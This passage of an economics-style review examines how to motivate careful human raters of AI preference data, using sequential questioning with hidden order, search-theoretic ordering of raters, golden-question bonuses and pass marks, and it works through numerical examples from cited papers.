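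All of these certainties are correct only if the raters' errors are independent. If the same misleading cue can fool both of the first two raters, their agreement justifies much less than 94% certainty, and the principal stops asking too early.

Gerardi and Yariv report that an early draft of Gershkov and Szentes's paper, from 2004, made another restrictive assumption, that the principal has no preference between the options before she hears any evidence. This fits a comparison between two model answers but not a search for rare faults. If 90% of answers are fine and a rater who is right 80% of the time reports a fault, the answer is still more likely to be good than bad (about 69% to 31%), so one rater's work cannot change the decision.

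### Overruling the evidence on purpose

A scheme is *ex post efficient* if the principal always makes the decision that looks best given the reports she has collected. But a scheme that sometimes wastes information can lead more raters to gather it, because they choose their effort before the reports exist.

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, work this out for a committee whose members know its size and all report at once. The designer looks for distortions that induce the most effort with the least damage to the decision. For many combinations of costs and accuracies, the best rule is not ex post efficient.

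The three-rater example shows this on a small scale. Suppose the principal asks all three raters at once, and each values a right decision at $5.10, slightly less than the $5.21 needed. Working is worth $0.49 to the third rater, so she guesses, and the decision is right 80% of the time. The principal then announces that she will follow any unanimous vote but overturn a random 17% of 2–1 votes.

This takes some influence away from a rater when the other two disagree. But it gives her influence when they agree, because if they are right, her correct answer makes the vote unanimous and protects it from being overturned. The other two agree 68% of the time, so she gains influence overall. Her work now raises the chance of a right decision by 0.098, which is just worth her $0.50. All three work, and the decision is right 84.7% of the time, even though the principal knowingly takes the worse-supported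 side in some close votes.

The trick only works here if raters are right more than about 79% of the time. Less accurate raters disagree more often, so more of their influence comes from close votes, and weakening those votes takes away more influence than it adds. Gershkov and Szentes similarly find, in their sequential setting, that requiring ex post efficiency loses nothing when signals are imprecise enough.

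They also find that it does leave the principal worse off when the work takes raters little enough effort. This is plausibly because it is then worth asking many people, and in a large, accurate group a single answer almost never decides the vote. A principal willing to distort other decisions slightly can let each answer change the outcome in situations that come up far more often.

I would not take this as advice to overturn votes, though, at least when positions are hidden.

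Suppose each rater values a right decision at $4. The three-rater scheme with hidden positions then narrowly fails to motivate raters to work, because working is worth only $0.497 to each of them. The principal could fix this by overruling the third rater one time in twelve, which would lower accuracy to 0.880. Or she could stop after one answer in a random 2% of cases. Since no rater would know whether her case was one of these, all of them would work, and accuracy would be 0.894. Stopping early is the better fix, and it never requires the principal to decide against the evidence she holds.

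### Keeping to the rule

Even an ex post efficient scheme can require the principal to stop when she would rather continue. For example, after a 2–1 vote she is 80% sure, but if more raters are available, she could keep asking until one answer leads by two votes and be 94% sure.

Although the first three raters have done their work by then, continuing does harm if raters expect her to do it. The last row of the table above then applies, and a right decision has to be worth $7.08 to them. Raters who value it at $5 would have worked under the announced rule, but not all of them will work if they expect her to continue.

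A principal who pays a fee per answer may be tempted to do the opposite and stop too soon, after one answer. In this example, that lowers accuracy from 0.896 to 0.800. It does not weaken any rater's reason to work, since a rater whose answer may be the only one has more influence.

Raters who don't know their positions and never learn how many people the principal asked cannot tell whether she stopped when she said she would. The principal could let software apply the stopping rule, have an outsider audit it, or publish the full sequence of answers after each decision. Publishing past sequences does not harm the scheme, because raters are supposed to know how often it runs to a third answer, and they still don't know their own place in the next sequence. None of these measures helps if the principal can secretly start a second round of questions under another name.

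Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that their principal has more power to commit than is natural in some of their examples, and suggest reading the results in those cases as the most she could achieve. Without that power, she may do better with a different arrangement. Shen cites a 2002 model by Wolinsky in which a decision-maker with limited commitment benefits from dividing experts into small groups.

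### Whether raters report what they find

The departments in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model have to prove what they claim. A rater only states an opinion, so the scheme must also give her a reason to state it truthfully.

With two possible answers and a shared goal, the condition that makes a rater work also makes her report truthfully. Gerardi and Yariv require that a committee member prefer working and reporting truthfully to saying either A or B without looking. A rater who planned to say A whatever she found would do better to say it without working, so a rater who chooses to work must intend to use what she finds.

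The argument is weaker when raters use a finer scale. A rater who chooses among six degrees of preference can do the work, pick the right side and still exaggerate how strongly she feels, and a rater who skipped the work could not imitate that. The argument also relies on a shared goal. Shen's consultants sometimes prefer to recommend the less popular option, because if it wins, fewer rivals will have recommended it and each consultant who did will have a better chance of the job.

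As in the hiring committee, there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody looks. For example, everyone might choose whichever answer appears on the left. The principal can prevent this by randomizing which answer appears on the left for each rater. The choices of raters who don't look are then random and often disagree. Once asked, a rater who works gains 0.18, so anyone who values a right decision at $2.78 or more would rather work than choose without looking.

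### Clues about position

A rater may work out her position without being told. If she knows that the principal posted the question at 9:00 and it reaches her at 9:01, she is probably first. Ben-Porath and colleagues raise this problem and treat their result as a benchmark when people can tell how long the process has been running.

The scheme still works if raters get weak clues. When raters value a right decision at $4.50, a rater will work if she thinks she has at least a 7.4% chance of being third. With no clues, that chance is 13.8%. She will still work if a clue lowers it by a third, but she will guess if a clue halves it. The closer raters' value for a right decision is to the $4.03 minimum, the weaker the clue needed to make them guess.

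The principal can keep the timing of a request from revealing its place in the order by starting questions at different times and holding some of them back, so that a first request may arrive as late as a third. This causes delays, so it works best with a large stock of questions, where each rater can work on one while others wait. She also has to draw a new random order each time, because if she always starts with her most trusted rater, that person will soon notice.

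Raters who talk to each other are harder to deal with. If two of them find that they judged the same question, they can compare when they judged it, and the later one may learn the earlier one's answer. Drawing raters from a large pool makes this rare, but a company with only six specialists in a field can't do that.

It is also unclear how closely people follow this reasoning. In a laboratory experiment reported by Roy, eight players decided whether to contribute to a public good. They contributed much more when they moved in sequence, did not know their position and saw some earlier choices than when they all moved at once. But they contributed just as much when they knew their position. The players were giving to a common pot rather than judging a question, and they could see some earlier choices, which Gershkov and Szentes's scheme rules out. Still, the gain from a hidden position depends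 on raters working out, at least roughly, how likely they are to be asked when it matters, and a principal should test whether hers do before accepting the delay.

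## Deciding whom to ask first when raters differ

In Gershkov and Szentes's model, committee members are interchangeable, so the principal can pick the next one at random. Raters usually differ from one another. A pharmacist may check a dosage in five minutes when a general rater needs an hour, and some raters have better judgement than others. Ben-Porath and colleagues work out the best order when people differ in both respects.

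Like the university departments competing for a job slot, every agent wants the principal's one prize. Giving it to agent i is worth vᵢ, between 0 and 1, to the principal, but nobody knows vᵢ at the start. Agent i can learn vᵢ and get proof of it at a cost cᵢ, measured as a share of what the prize is worth to him. No money changes hands. The principal bears none of this cost and commits to her rules in advance. The results described here come from the August 2026 draft, and Lipman (2026) lists the paper in his CV as a working paper.

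In rating work, the prize could be a better-paid assignment or a place in an expert pool, and the evidence could be the score on a long qualifying test. The result can then apply to a rater who cares only about pay, not about how well the principal chooses, because the prize is worth money to her.

### Two equal raters and one place

Suppose a place in the pool is worth $200 to each of two raters, and each rater's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principal tests both at once and takes the higher scorer, each has an even chance of getting the place, so each will do the test properly only if it costs her $100 or less. With N equal raters, each has a 1/N chance, so testing them all at once fails when the test costs each rater more than 1/N of the place's value. With ten raters, the limit is $20 each.

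Now suppose the principal tests one rater first and gives her the place if she scores above 0.6. Otherwise, the principal tests the other rater too and gives the place to whoever scored higher.

- A rater who knows she is first wins outright 40% of the time. If she falls short, she wins only when the other rater also scores below 0.6 and does worse than her, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.18. Her chance is 0.58.
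- A rater who knows she is second also scores above 0.6 with probability 0.4. If she doesn't, she is level with a rival who also fell short, which adds 0.6 × ½ = 0.30. Her chance is 0.70.
- A rater who doesn't know her position has a chance of 0.625. The principal runs 1.6 tests on average and always awards the place, so each test wins with probability 1/1.6.

A rater who skips the test gets nothing, so each of these chances is also the highest cost she will accept, as a share of the prize. In dollars, these limits are $116, $140 and $125. If the test costs each rater $120, a rater who knows she is first will skip it, but both raters will take it if their positions are hidden.

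The winner's average value is 0.656. It would be 0.667 if the principal could get both raters to take the test every time, and 0.5 if she picked the winner without evidence.

Most of that gain comes from asking the raters in turn, and hiding the order adds very little. At a cost of $125, the principal could announce who goes first and compensate that rater for the worse position by adding 0.075 to their score whenever she compares the two. Both raters would still do the test, and the average value would be 0.654. Some value is lost because the added 0.075 sometimes gives the place to the weaker rater.

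### Larger pools and lower standards

With more than two equal raters, the best rule has the same form. The principal draws a random order, keeps it secret, and stops at the first score above a threshold. If nobody reaches it, she gives the place to the best of them. When the cost c is above 1/N, the threshold satisfies

1/c = 1 + F + F² + … + Fᴺ⁻¹,

where F is the chance that one rater falls short of it. The terms on the right are the chances that the principal gets as far as the first rater, the second, and so on, so they add up to the average number of tests.

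If the test costs each rater 0.4 of the prize, or $80, the rule works out as follows:

| Raters available | Threshold | Raters tested, on average | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none, the principal tests both | 2.0 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.800 |

A principal with more raters to choose from accepts a lower score. If the required score stayed the same, each rater would be less likely to win and would no longer find the test worth the effort.

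Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that, when raters are equal, the principal never does better by excluding some of them to keep the standard high. The average number of tests stays at 2.5 however many raters there are, but a larger pool lets her distribute the tests better, by stopping after one test more often and continuing for longer when the scores are poor.

The threshold also drops if the principal would rather leave the place empty than give it to someone weak. If two raters again have a cost of 0.625 and an empty place is worth 0.4 to her, the formulas lower the threshold from 0.60 to about 0.52. After testing both, she also has to accept a best score as low as 0.22, even though she would prefer to leave the place empty. If she left it empty whenever both scored below 0.4, the raters would win too rarely to bother with the test.

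### Bonuses and tiers

Suppose the test costs Ana $100 and Ben $150, the place is still worth $200 to each, and their scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Once asked, Ana needs a 50% chance of winning for the test to be worth taking, and Ben needs 75%.

Under the best procedure, the principal tests Ana first and gives her the place if she scores above 0.67. Otherwise the principal tests Ben and adds 0.09 to his score before comparing the two. Ana wins half the time overall, and Ben wins three quarters of the time when he is tested. The winner's average value is 0.658. If Ben went first, the principal would have to lower the threshold to 0.5 and add 0.25 to his score when comparing the two, and the average would fall to 0.630.

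In the general version, the principal adds a fixed bonus λᵢ to each agent's value, and this bonus is positive only for agents whose effort condition limits what the principal can do. In the example, Ben's bonus is about 0.12 and Ana's is about 0.03, which gives Ben his advantage of 0.09.

She also sorts the agents into *tiers*. She starts with the top tier, asks its members in random order, and stops if one of them beats that tier's threshold. If none does, she lowers the threshold and checks whether anyone she has already asked clears the new one. If nobody does, she moves on to the next tier. If she ends up asking everyone, the agent with the highest value after bonuses wins.

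With two quick raters whose cost is 0.4 of the prize and a slow one whose cost is 0.7, the numbers are:

1. The principal tests the quick raters in random order and stops at a score above 0.80.
2. If both fall short, the threshold drops to 0.63, and the better of them wins if she has cleared it.
3. Otherwise the principal tests the slow rater, whose score gets 0.12 more than the others' in the comparison.

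The winner's average value is 0.734, compared with 0.667 if the principal leaves the slow rater out.

The threshold has to fall at some point, because the slow rater finds the test worthwhile only when the competition is weak. If the principal lowers it only after testing both quick raters, she doesn't settle for a score of 0.7 while a quick rater is still untested. With a single threshold, she would have to set it at 0.68 from the start. That still gives an average of 0.731, so the extra threshold is hardly worth explaining to three people. Ben-Porath and colleagues expect tiers to matter when the agents are very unequal.

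Raters with different costs can share a tier. Under the formulas, if there are two raters and one has a cost of 0.62 of the prize, the order should be random as long as the other's cost is between about 0.55 and 0.68. The second rater becomes less likely to go first as his cost rises through that range. Small errors in estimating costs therefore change the odds of going first rather than suddenly reversing the order.

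Ben-Porath and colleagues call one agent *stronger* than another if his cost is no higher and his chance of exceeding any given value is no lower. They prove that the principal asks the stronger agent at least as often as the weaker one. If the two are in different tiers, the stronger one is in the higher tier. If she never asks the stronger one, she never asks the weaker one either. The theorem does not cover the choice between a low-cost, mediocre rater and a high-cost, excellent one. There, the principal has to calculate the whole scheme for her particular raters, and Ben-Porath and colleagues found no general rule for how it changes as one person's cost rises.

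### Weitzman's search rule

The tiers and thresholds come from a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman about a person searching through closed boxes. Each box holds an uncertain reward and costs something to open. The searcher can open as many as she likes but keeps only one reward. Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value* σ, defined by

cost of opening = average of max(reward − σ, 0).

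A searcher who already has a reward equal to a box's reservation value, σ, is indifferent between stopping and opening that box. The best policy is to open boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) repeats Weitzman's example. Box A holds 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to open. Box B holds 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and costs 20 to open. Box A is better on average and cheaper, but its reservation value is 70 and box B's is 140, so the searcher should open B first. That earns her 78 on average, compared with 75 if she starts with A. If she starts with B and finds 240, she saves the cost of opening A, whereas if she starts with A, B is still worth opening whatever she finds.

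The principal in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model pays nothing to ask for evidence, so she seems to have no boxes to pay for. But each agent must win often enough to cover his costs:

chance that agent i wins ≥ cᵢ × chance that the principal asks him.

The usual way to maximize something under such a condition is to add the condition to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and then maximize without the constraint. With a multiplier of λᵢ on agent i's condition, the principal gains vᵢ + λᵢ if he wins and loses λᵢcᵢ whenever she asks him. This is Weitzman's problem, with a reward of vᵢ + λᵢ and an opening cost of λᵢcᵢ. The bonuses are the multipliers, the thresholds come from the reservation values, and a tier is a group of agents with the same reservation value.

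The same rule explains why the principal never asks some agents. If an agent's reservation value is lower than the bonus of someone in a higher tier, the higher-tier agent wins even after proving a value of zero, and the principal stops searching before reaching the lower-tier agent.

Weitzman's rule leaves the order within a tier open, because a searcher doesn't care which of two tied boxes she opens first. Agents do care, since going first means facing more competition. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the principal can still draw a random order within each tier before any results come in, and do just as well as with an order that depends on the evidence so far. To prove this, they take a 1991 theorem by Kim Border about which combinations of winning chances a rule for awarding a single prize can produce, and adapt it to the chances of being asked.

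### Why the lowest cost often goes first

The fixed order in Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's hiring committee also runs from the members who find the work least burdensome to those who find it most burdensome, although the members aren't competing. A late committee member's answer is more likely to settle the vote, and a late competitor for a prize knows that no earlier competitor did well, because the principal would have stopped. In both cases, being asked late gives people more reason to do the work, so the late positions should go to those who find it most burdensome.

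The order reverses when late workers have less reason to make an effort. *Incentivizing Sequential Crowdsourcing Systems* (Luo, 2023) studies jobs that pass through several stages, such as editing a text, where one group marks the mistakes, another corrects them and a third checks the corrections. The client sees only whether the whole job succeeded and pays everyone on that basis. Workers know whether those before them made an effort, and if one worker shirks, everyone in the later stages shirks too. Shirking early therefore puts a worker's own pay at much greater risk than shirking late. Luo finds that the client should pay more for later stages, put no more workers on them than on earlier ones, and assign them to the workers with the lowest costs.

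In all three models, the cheapest raters should take the positions with the weakest reason to work, so a principal who wants to order raters by cost must first identify those positions. These positions are usually at the start when several raters judge the same pair of answers and the principal stops early. They are at the end when one rater's work feeds into the next one's and pay depends on the final product.

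### From a qualifying test to ordinary rating

The theorem depends on evidence that nobody can fake. A qualifying test marked against known answers comes close to this, but an opinion about two model answers does not. When raters give opinions, a guess can also win, so a rater will bear less cost to do the work. If working gives her a 62.5% chance of the place and guessing gives her 25%, she will bear a cost of up to 37.5% of its value, or $75 instead of the $125 she would bear if a guess could never win. Shen's consultants can't prove that their recommendations are right either, but they are all alike, so Shen's model does not help in choosing whom to ask first.

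Even with a good test, the prize motivates raters to work on the test but not on the thousands of flat-fee comparisons that follow. The principal could let places expire and rerun the contest, or choose members by the quality of their ordinary work if she could measure it.

Commitment is also harder here than in a vote. Under the best rule, the principal stops at the first score above the threshold, although she would lose nothing by running another test and might find someone better. The bonus requires her to give Ben the place even when Ana has scored up to 0.09 higher. A manager who sees both scores will want to choose Ana, and if Ben expects her to do that, he won't take the test.

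The principal also needs to know what the test costs each rater and how good each is likely to be. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that she does, and that the raters know no more than she does at the start. If the principal has to ask raters about their costs, they have a reason to exaggerate. When Ana tells the truth, her expected gain is zero, because she wins a $200 place half the time and the test costs her $100. If Ana claims a cost of $150, the principal will treat her and Ben alike, testing Ana two thirds of the time and letting her win 75% of the time once tested. Since the test actually costs Ana $100, she gains $33 on average.

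The best order depends on the raters' likely scores as well as their costs. Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher knows how the reward in each box is distributed and that the rewards are independent. Past work can give a rough idea of a rater's likely score, but raters who took the same training course may do well or badly together. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when rewards are correlated and the searcher has to learn about them from past samples, finding even a near-optimal policy can take an exponential number of samples. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers a searcher who does not know how the rewards are distributed.

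Luo's scheme orders crowd workers by cost and accounts for hidden effort, which covers part of what a rating company would need. But it doesn't estimate the workers' skill, and the client needs to know their costs to order them.

Other work tries to learn about workers from their behavior and uses the results to set their pay. In *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), the designer doesn't know how workers' costs are distributed or how accurate they are with and without effort, and learns both from the labels they submit. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) asks workers to report their costs and allows for some misreporting. If a worker reports a cost above a cut-off, whether he gets a bonus depends on a simulated draw instead of his answers. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) treats costs as private and does not ask for them.

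*Learning to Incentivize* has to assume that costs have the same distribution for every task, which suits specialists poorly. A pharmacist is quick with dosages but may be as slow as anyone else with tax law, so a principal who wants to use her well needs a separate cost estimate for each kind of question.

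## Paying against known answers, and choosing when a rater reports

A rater who cares only about pay has no stake in the decision until the principal gives her one. The principal can pay for a correct group decision, as in Ronen and Wahrmann's scheme, or pay each rater for her own correct answer. Suppose the principal in the three-rater example can find out the truth after every decision, perhaps by having an expert spend a day on it. She pays no other fee, and when she asks the raters in turn, she hides their positions in the order.

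| What the bonus rewards | How the principal asks | Bonus needed per rater | Average bill per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right group decision | All at once | $5.21 | $14.00 |
| A right group decision | In turn | $4.03 | $8.25 |
| The rater's own right answer | All at once | $1.67 | $4.00 |
| The rater's own right answer | In turn | $1.67 | $3.09 |

Working raises a rater's chance of being right by 0.3 whatever her place in the order, so a bonus for her own correct answer only needs to satisfy 0.3 × bonus ≥ $0.50. With this bonus, asking raters in turn saves money only because the principal asks fewer of them, and it doesn't give any rater a stronger reason to work.

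A group bonus makes little sense when raters choose between two answers, because once the principal knows whether the group was right, she knows which answer was right and can score each rater separately. Group bonuses suit cases like Ronen and Wahrmann's five managers, where the company may never learn whether each manager's own report was true.

Individual pay makes it even more important to hide earlier answers. Suppose the second rater hears what the first one chose. If she copies it, she is right 80% of the time. If she works and finds the same thing, she gives the answer she would have copied anyway. If she finds the opposite, both answers are equally likely, so copying would have done just as well. She is right 80% of the time whether or not she works, so no bonus for getting her own answer right will make her work.

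In the cheapest scheme, a careful rater still earns $1.33 on average for work that costs her $0.50. The extra $0.83 equals what a guesser would earn by luck. The principal could avoid paying this extra by paying $0.83 for a right answer and charging $0.83 for a wrong one. Careful raters would then average $0.50 and guessers nothing. But few people would take a job that charges them for honest mistakes, so the examples below assume that pay cannot fall below zero.

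### Known-answer items

A principal who could check every question would not need raters. What she can do is mix in some known-answer items and pay only for those. If they make up a share g of the items, and raters can't tell which ones they are, the effort condition is

g × bonus × (accuracy with work − accuracy without) ≥ cost of the work.

With g at 5% and the usual numbers, the condition becomes 0.05 × bonus × 0.3 ≥ $0.50, so the bonus must be at least $33.33 per scored item.

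The average bill hardly depends on g. If five items in a batch of 100 are scored, a careful rater gets four of the five right on average and earns $133, or $1.33 per item, the same as if all 100 were scored. The company also pays for five answers it already had, which adds about 5% to the price of each new label.

Scoring fewer items saves some of that 5% but makes pay much riskier. With one scored item per hundred, the bonus is $166.67, and one careful rater in five earns nothing for work that cost her $50. Risk-averse raters will want higher average pay to accept this. Large bonuses also make it harder for the principal to keep her promise, because she has to pay a lot for an answer she has no use for. And at $33 per answer, raters have reason to tell each other which items are scored.

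For specialists, the bonuses become impractically large. At the $120 an hour that recruiters advertised for software engineers, if each comparison takes an hour and 5% of items are scored, the bonus would have to be $8,000 per scored item. The company could score half the items, which would reduce the bonus to $800, but engineers would then spend half their paid time on questions the company has already answered.

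The bonus also has to rise if the known-answer items have flaws:

- **Raters recognize some of them.** Suppose a rater can spot half of the scored items. She works on those and treats the rest as ordinary. An item she doesn't recognize now has only a 2.6% chance of counting, so it takes a bonus of $65 to make her work on it. If she can spot all of them, no bonus will make her work on anything else.
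- **Some of the recorded answers are wrong.** If 5% of them are, a careful rater matches the record 77% of the time instead of 80%, while a guesser still matches it half the time. The bonus rises to about $37, and some careful raters lose money for being right.

### One bonus for a whole batch

The principal can also score several items together. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study this as a teacher's problem. The teacher sets several tasks, can't see how hard the student works on each, and can award only a limited total grade.

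In their model, a student who works on a task finds the answer with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. For a single task with two equally likely answers, the smallest top reward that makes him work is 2 × cost / p. A rater in the three-rater example fits this model if she finds the answer 60% of the time and guesses otherwise, since she is then right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. The formula again gives $1.67.

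The rule that achieves this minimum also pays half the reward, $0.83, to a rater who admits she could not tell. Guessing by coin flip for $1.67 earns $0.83 on average, so the option costs the principal nothing extra, and the principal learns which answers would have been guesses.

Hartline and colleagues study two simple rules for rewarding work on several tasks. One adds up separate scores for each task and caps the total. The other pays the full reward above a pass mark and nothing below it. For any set of tasks, the better of the two achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule could. The capped sum suits cases where the total score is fairly predictable, for example because there are many tasks, and the pass mark suits the rest.

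A pass mark is a natural thing to try when only five items in a batch of 100 are scored. Suppose the rater doesn't know which five count, and can work on any share of the items, from none to all. Working on all 100 costs her $50.

| Rule | Careful rater passes | Guesser passes | Bonus needed | Average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bonus per right answer | (no pass mark) | (no pass mark) | $33.33 each | $133 |
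| Pass at 3 of 5 | 94% | 50% | $217 | $204 |
| Pass at 4 of 5 | 74% | 19% | $91 | $67 |
| Pass at 5 of 5 | 33% | 3% | $169 | $55 |

A pass mark of four halves the bill, because guessers rarely reach it, so the company pays less for lucky guesses. But a quarter of careful raters get nothing for the whole batch, which would make it hard to keep good people.

The lenient pass mark is the most expensive because a careful rater passes it so easily that she can skip some items and still expect to pass. A bonus of $113 would be enough to make her prefer working on every item to working on none, but it takes $217 to stop her from skipping some.

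If the company uses a pass mark, it should also withhold results until the batch is over. Once a rater knows that she has passed with four right or failed with two wrong, she will guess on the rest, however large the bonus. If careful raters heard each result as it came in, 59% of them would have no reason to work after their fourth scored item.

### Easing off toward the pass mark

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu and colleagues) and the related *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyse this kind of corner-cutting in general among preference annotators. In both papers, the annotator picks any level of care, the company inspects n of her labels, and she gets a bonus if they pass a test. She dislikes risk, so the company has to compensate her for the chance of failing despite good work.

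Inspecting more labels makes the test more reliable, which ought to help. If annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of care, the company's loss from not seeing effort would shrink exponentially as n grew, as Frick and colleagues had shown in 2023. But when care can vary continuously, the annotator responds to a more reliable test by easing off:

1. A little extra care improves her chance of passing only if she is close to the pass mark. As n grows, the range in which it helps gets narrower, in proportion to 1/√n.
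2. An annotator far above the mark is therefore wasting effort. She cuts back until she is only slightly above it, by an amount proportional to √(log n / n).
3. At that distance she still fails now and then, with a probability proportional to 1/√(n log n), and the company has to pay her for bearing that risk.

The company's loss shrinks at the same slow rate. Going from 100 inspected labels to 400 cuts it by a factor of about 2.3. Liu and colleagues prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, when pay is proportional to the share of labels that pass. The same increase then cuts the loss by a factor of four, and no other contract has a faster rate. These rates are for large n, and they don't show which contract is cheaper for a particular batch.

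The table gives a different result, with a pass mark of four beating separate bonuses, because it assumes that pay can't fall below zero and raters don't mind risk. The waste there is the money that goes to lucky guesses. In the two papers, the company can recover that money by lowering the base salary until the annotator is barely willing to take the job, which leaves the extra pay annotators need for taking on risk. A company whose raters need a steady income should probably give more weight to risk and so pay for each right answer.

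### Which items to score

The golden-questions paper uses its model to derive two rules for known-answer items. The answers should be close to certain, because a 50–50 item can't separate a thoughtful rater from a careless one. The items should also look like the rest, so that raters take the same care with all of them.

Liu and colleagues find such items by using an existing reward model to estimate the chance that people prefer one answer, then picking the items with estimates closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of items whose estimates were closest to 0 or 1. They suggest using a few tens of items, up to a hundred, because raters can game a small set more easily. They add that experts could screen the final selection.

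There is a case against scoring only the most certain items, and it depends on what carelessness looks like. If a careless rater flips a coin, certain items are ideal. But the same paper offers a second model, in which less care makes the rater respond less to the difference in quality between the two answers. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model by her level of care, θ, which lies between 0 and 1, so she picks the first answer with probability

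1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r₁ − r₂))).

Under this formula, if 99.99% of fully careful raters would agree on an item, a rater who takes half the care still gets it right 99% of the time, so a bonus on that item gives her almost no reason to take more care. On an ordinary item where 80% of careful raters agree, taking half the care lowers her accuracy from 80% to 67%. The formula implies that the best items for telling full care from slightly less are those on which about 92% of careful raters agree. On those items, taking half the care lowers her accuracy from 92% to 77%.

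The second model seems closer to how people skim. A rater who reads two answers quickly will notice if one is dangerous or nonsensical but miss an invented citation. If that is right, the company should use some harder items as well, even though their recorded answers are less reliable.

Liu and colleagues tested their selection method on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They asked 90 people to pick the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were scored. Everyone got a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if both scored answers were right. For 45 people, the method had selected the two scored pairs, with an estimated certainty above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and gave the answer to select.

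| Scored items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both scored items right | Accuracy, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the hidden items were 11 percentage points more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who failed, compared with 7 points for the instructed items. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups were small, since each set of 45 people was split again into those who passed and those who failed. Even those who failed were right at least 81% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed, which suggests that the ordinary pairs were easy too.

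The experiment is evidence that known-answer items can detect careless raters. The paper suggests that these hidden items also influence how carefully people work, but the experiment can't show this, or how much a bonus raises effort, because all 90 people were offered the bonus.

Another drawback of letting a reward model choose the items is that the model is confident in some of its mistakes. If such a mistake becomes a scored item, raters lose money for correcting it, even though companies buy human labels partly to correct the model's mistakes. Experts therefore need to screen the items.

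### Checking work that has no right answer

Many preference items have no certain answer. To check those, a company usually asks an expert to label some of them and counts how often the rater agrees. This works badly when careful people differ. Suppose 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts prefer the first answer. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. The gap is 0.08 instead of 0.3, so if the company checks 5% of items, the bonus needed to make the rater work rises from $33 to $125 per checked item.

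In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful at most 80% or 90% of the time. On three of four real preference datasets, the expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels, even with exact knowledge of what share of people prefer each answer. The fourth needs far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. For an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly check could take several hundred expert labels. As they point out, a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling, but it would still need a way to check the experts.

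One proposal is to give the annotator some items twice and check whether she repeats her choices. If a careful rater does so 90% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. This holds even on items that divide people evenly, because she is compared only with herself. According to the proposal's calculations, this method needs fewer checked items than expert review over a wide range of conditions, and its advantage is greatest where preferences are most divided.

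A rater can get a perfect consistency score without judging the answers, for example by always picking the longer one. The calculations don't cover this case, because they assume that careless labels are coin flips. Repeated items can therefore help to spot a tired rater who doesn't know that the company is checking, but it would be risky to pay a bonus on them alone, because following a simple rule would be the easiest way to earn it.

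### When one rater should report

A principal can also choose when a rater reports. She can ask for one answer at the end, or let the rater report whenever they find something and make the pay depend on the date. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) compares the two for a single forecaster who cares only about her reward, so the results carry over to a paid rater as long as the principal later learns the right answer.

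The forecaster has to predict whether some event will happen. In each period she can look for evidence, which takes effort. She may find a piece of evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts, after which there is nothing more to learn. The evidence may be weak, and it may point either way. Finding nothing can also be informative. If red flags turn up more easily in bad companies, a long search that finds none suggests the company is good.

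The principal can't see the forecaster's search or its results, and the forecaster can invent evidence without effort. The principal can set a reward, up to some maximum, that depends on the report, its date and what happens. She wants the forecaster to keep searching for as long as possible.

The best reward is hard to set because it depends on what the forecaster currently believes. Suppose she thinks the event has a two-thirds chance of happening. If the principal pays $100 for any correct prediction, she can say "yes" without looking and expect $67. If the principal pays $50 for a correct "yes" and $100 for a correct "no", she can expect $33 from either prediction without looking, and any evidence will help her choose between them. But as she searches and finds nothing, her belief changes. Once she thinks the chances are even, the two rewards should be equal.

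The obvious remedy is to adjust the rewards as her belief changes. But the principal can't usefully raise them over time, because a forecaster who found something early would keep it to herself until the price went up. She can only lower them, and a forecaster who expects lower rewards later has less reason to start. Li and Libgober prove that this leaves nothing to gain from adjusting rewards in three settings, where a single report at the end draws as much effort as any scheme could:

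- Finding nothing tells the forecaster nothing, so her belief stays the same and so do the best rewards.
- Any evidence she finds settles the question.
- Only one kind of evidence can turn up, as when there are red flags to find but no green ones.

Even then, when evidence is weak and of only one kind, the best scheme may include an option that pays something even if the prediction is wrong, rather than only a bonus for a correct one. A forecaster who finds weak evidence may still be unsure, and the safer option makes that outcome more attractive, so she has more reason to start searching.

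Pay that depends on the date draws more effort when evidence in both directions is unreliable and the forecaster's belief changes slowly while she finds nothing. Li and Libgober also compute a case with a search of up to ten periods. The event again has a two-thirds chance of happening at the start. Each period of searching turns up evidence as follows:

| | If the event will happen | If it will not |
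|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the event | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Evidence against it | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| Nothing | 17/30 | 7/10 |

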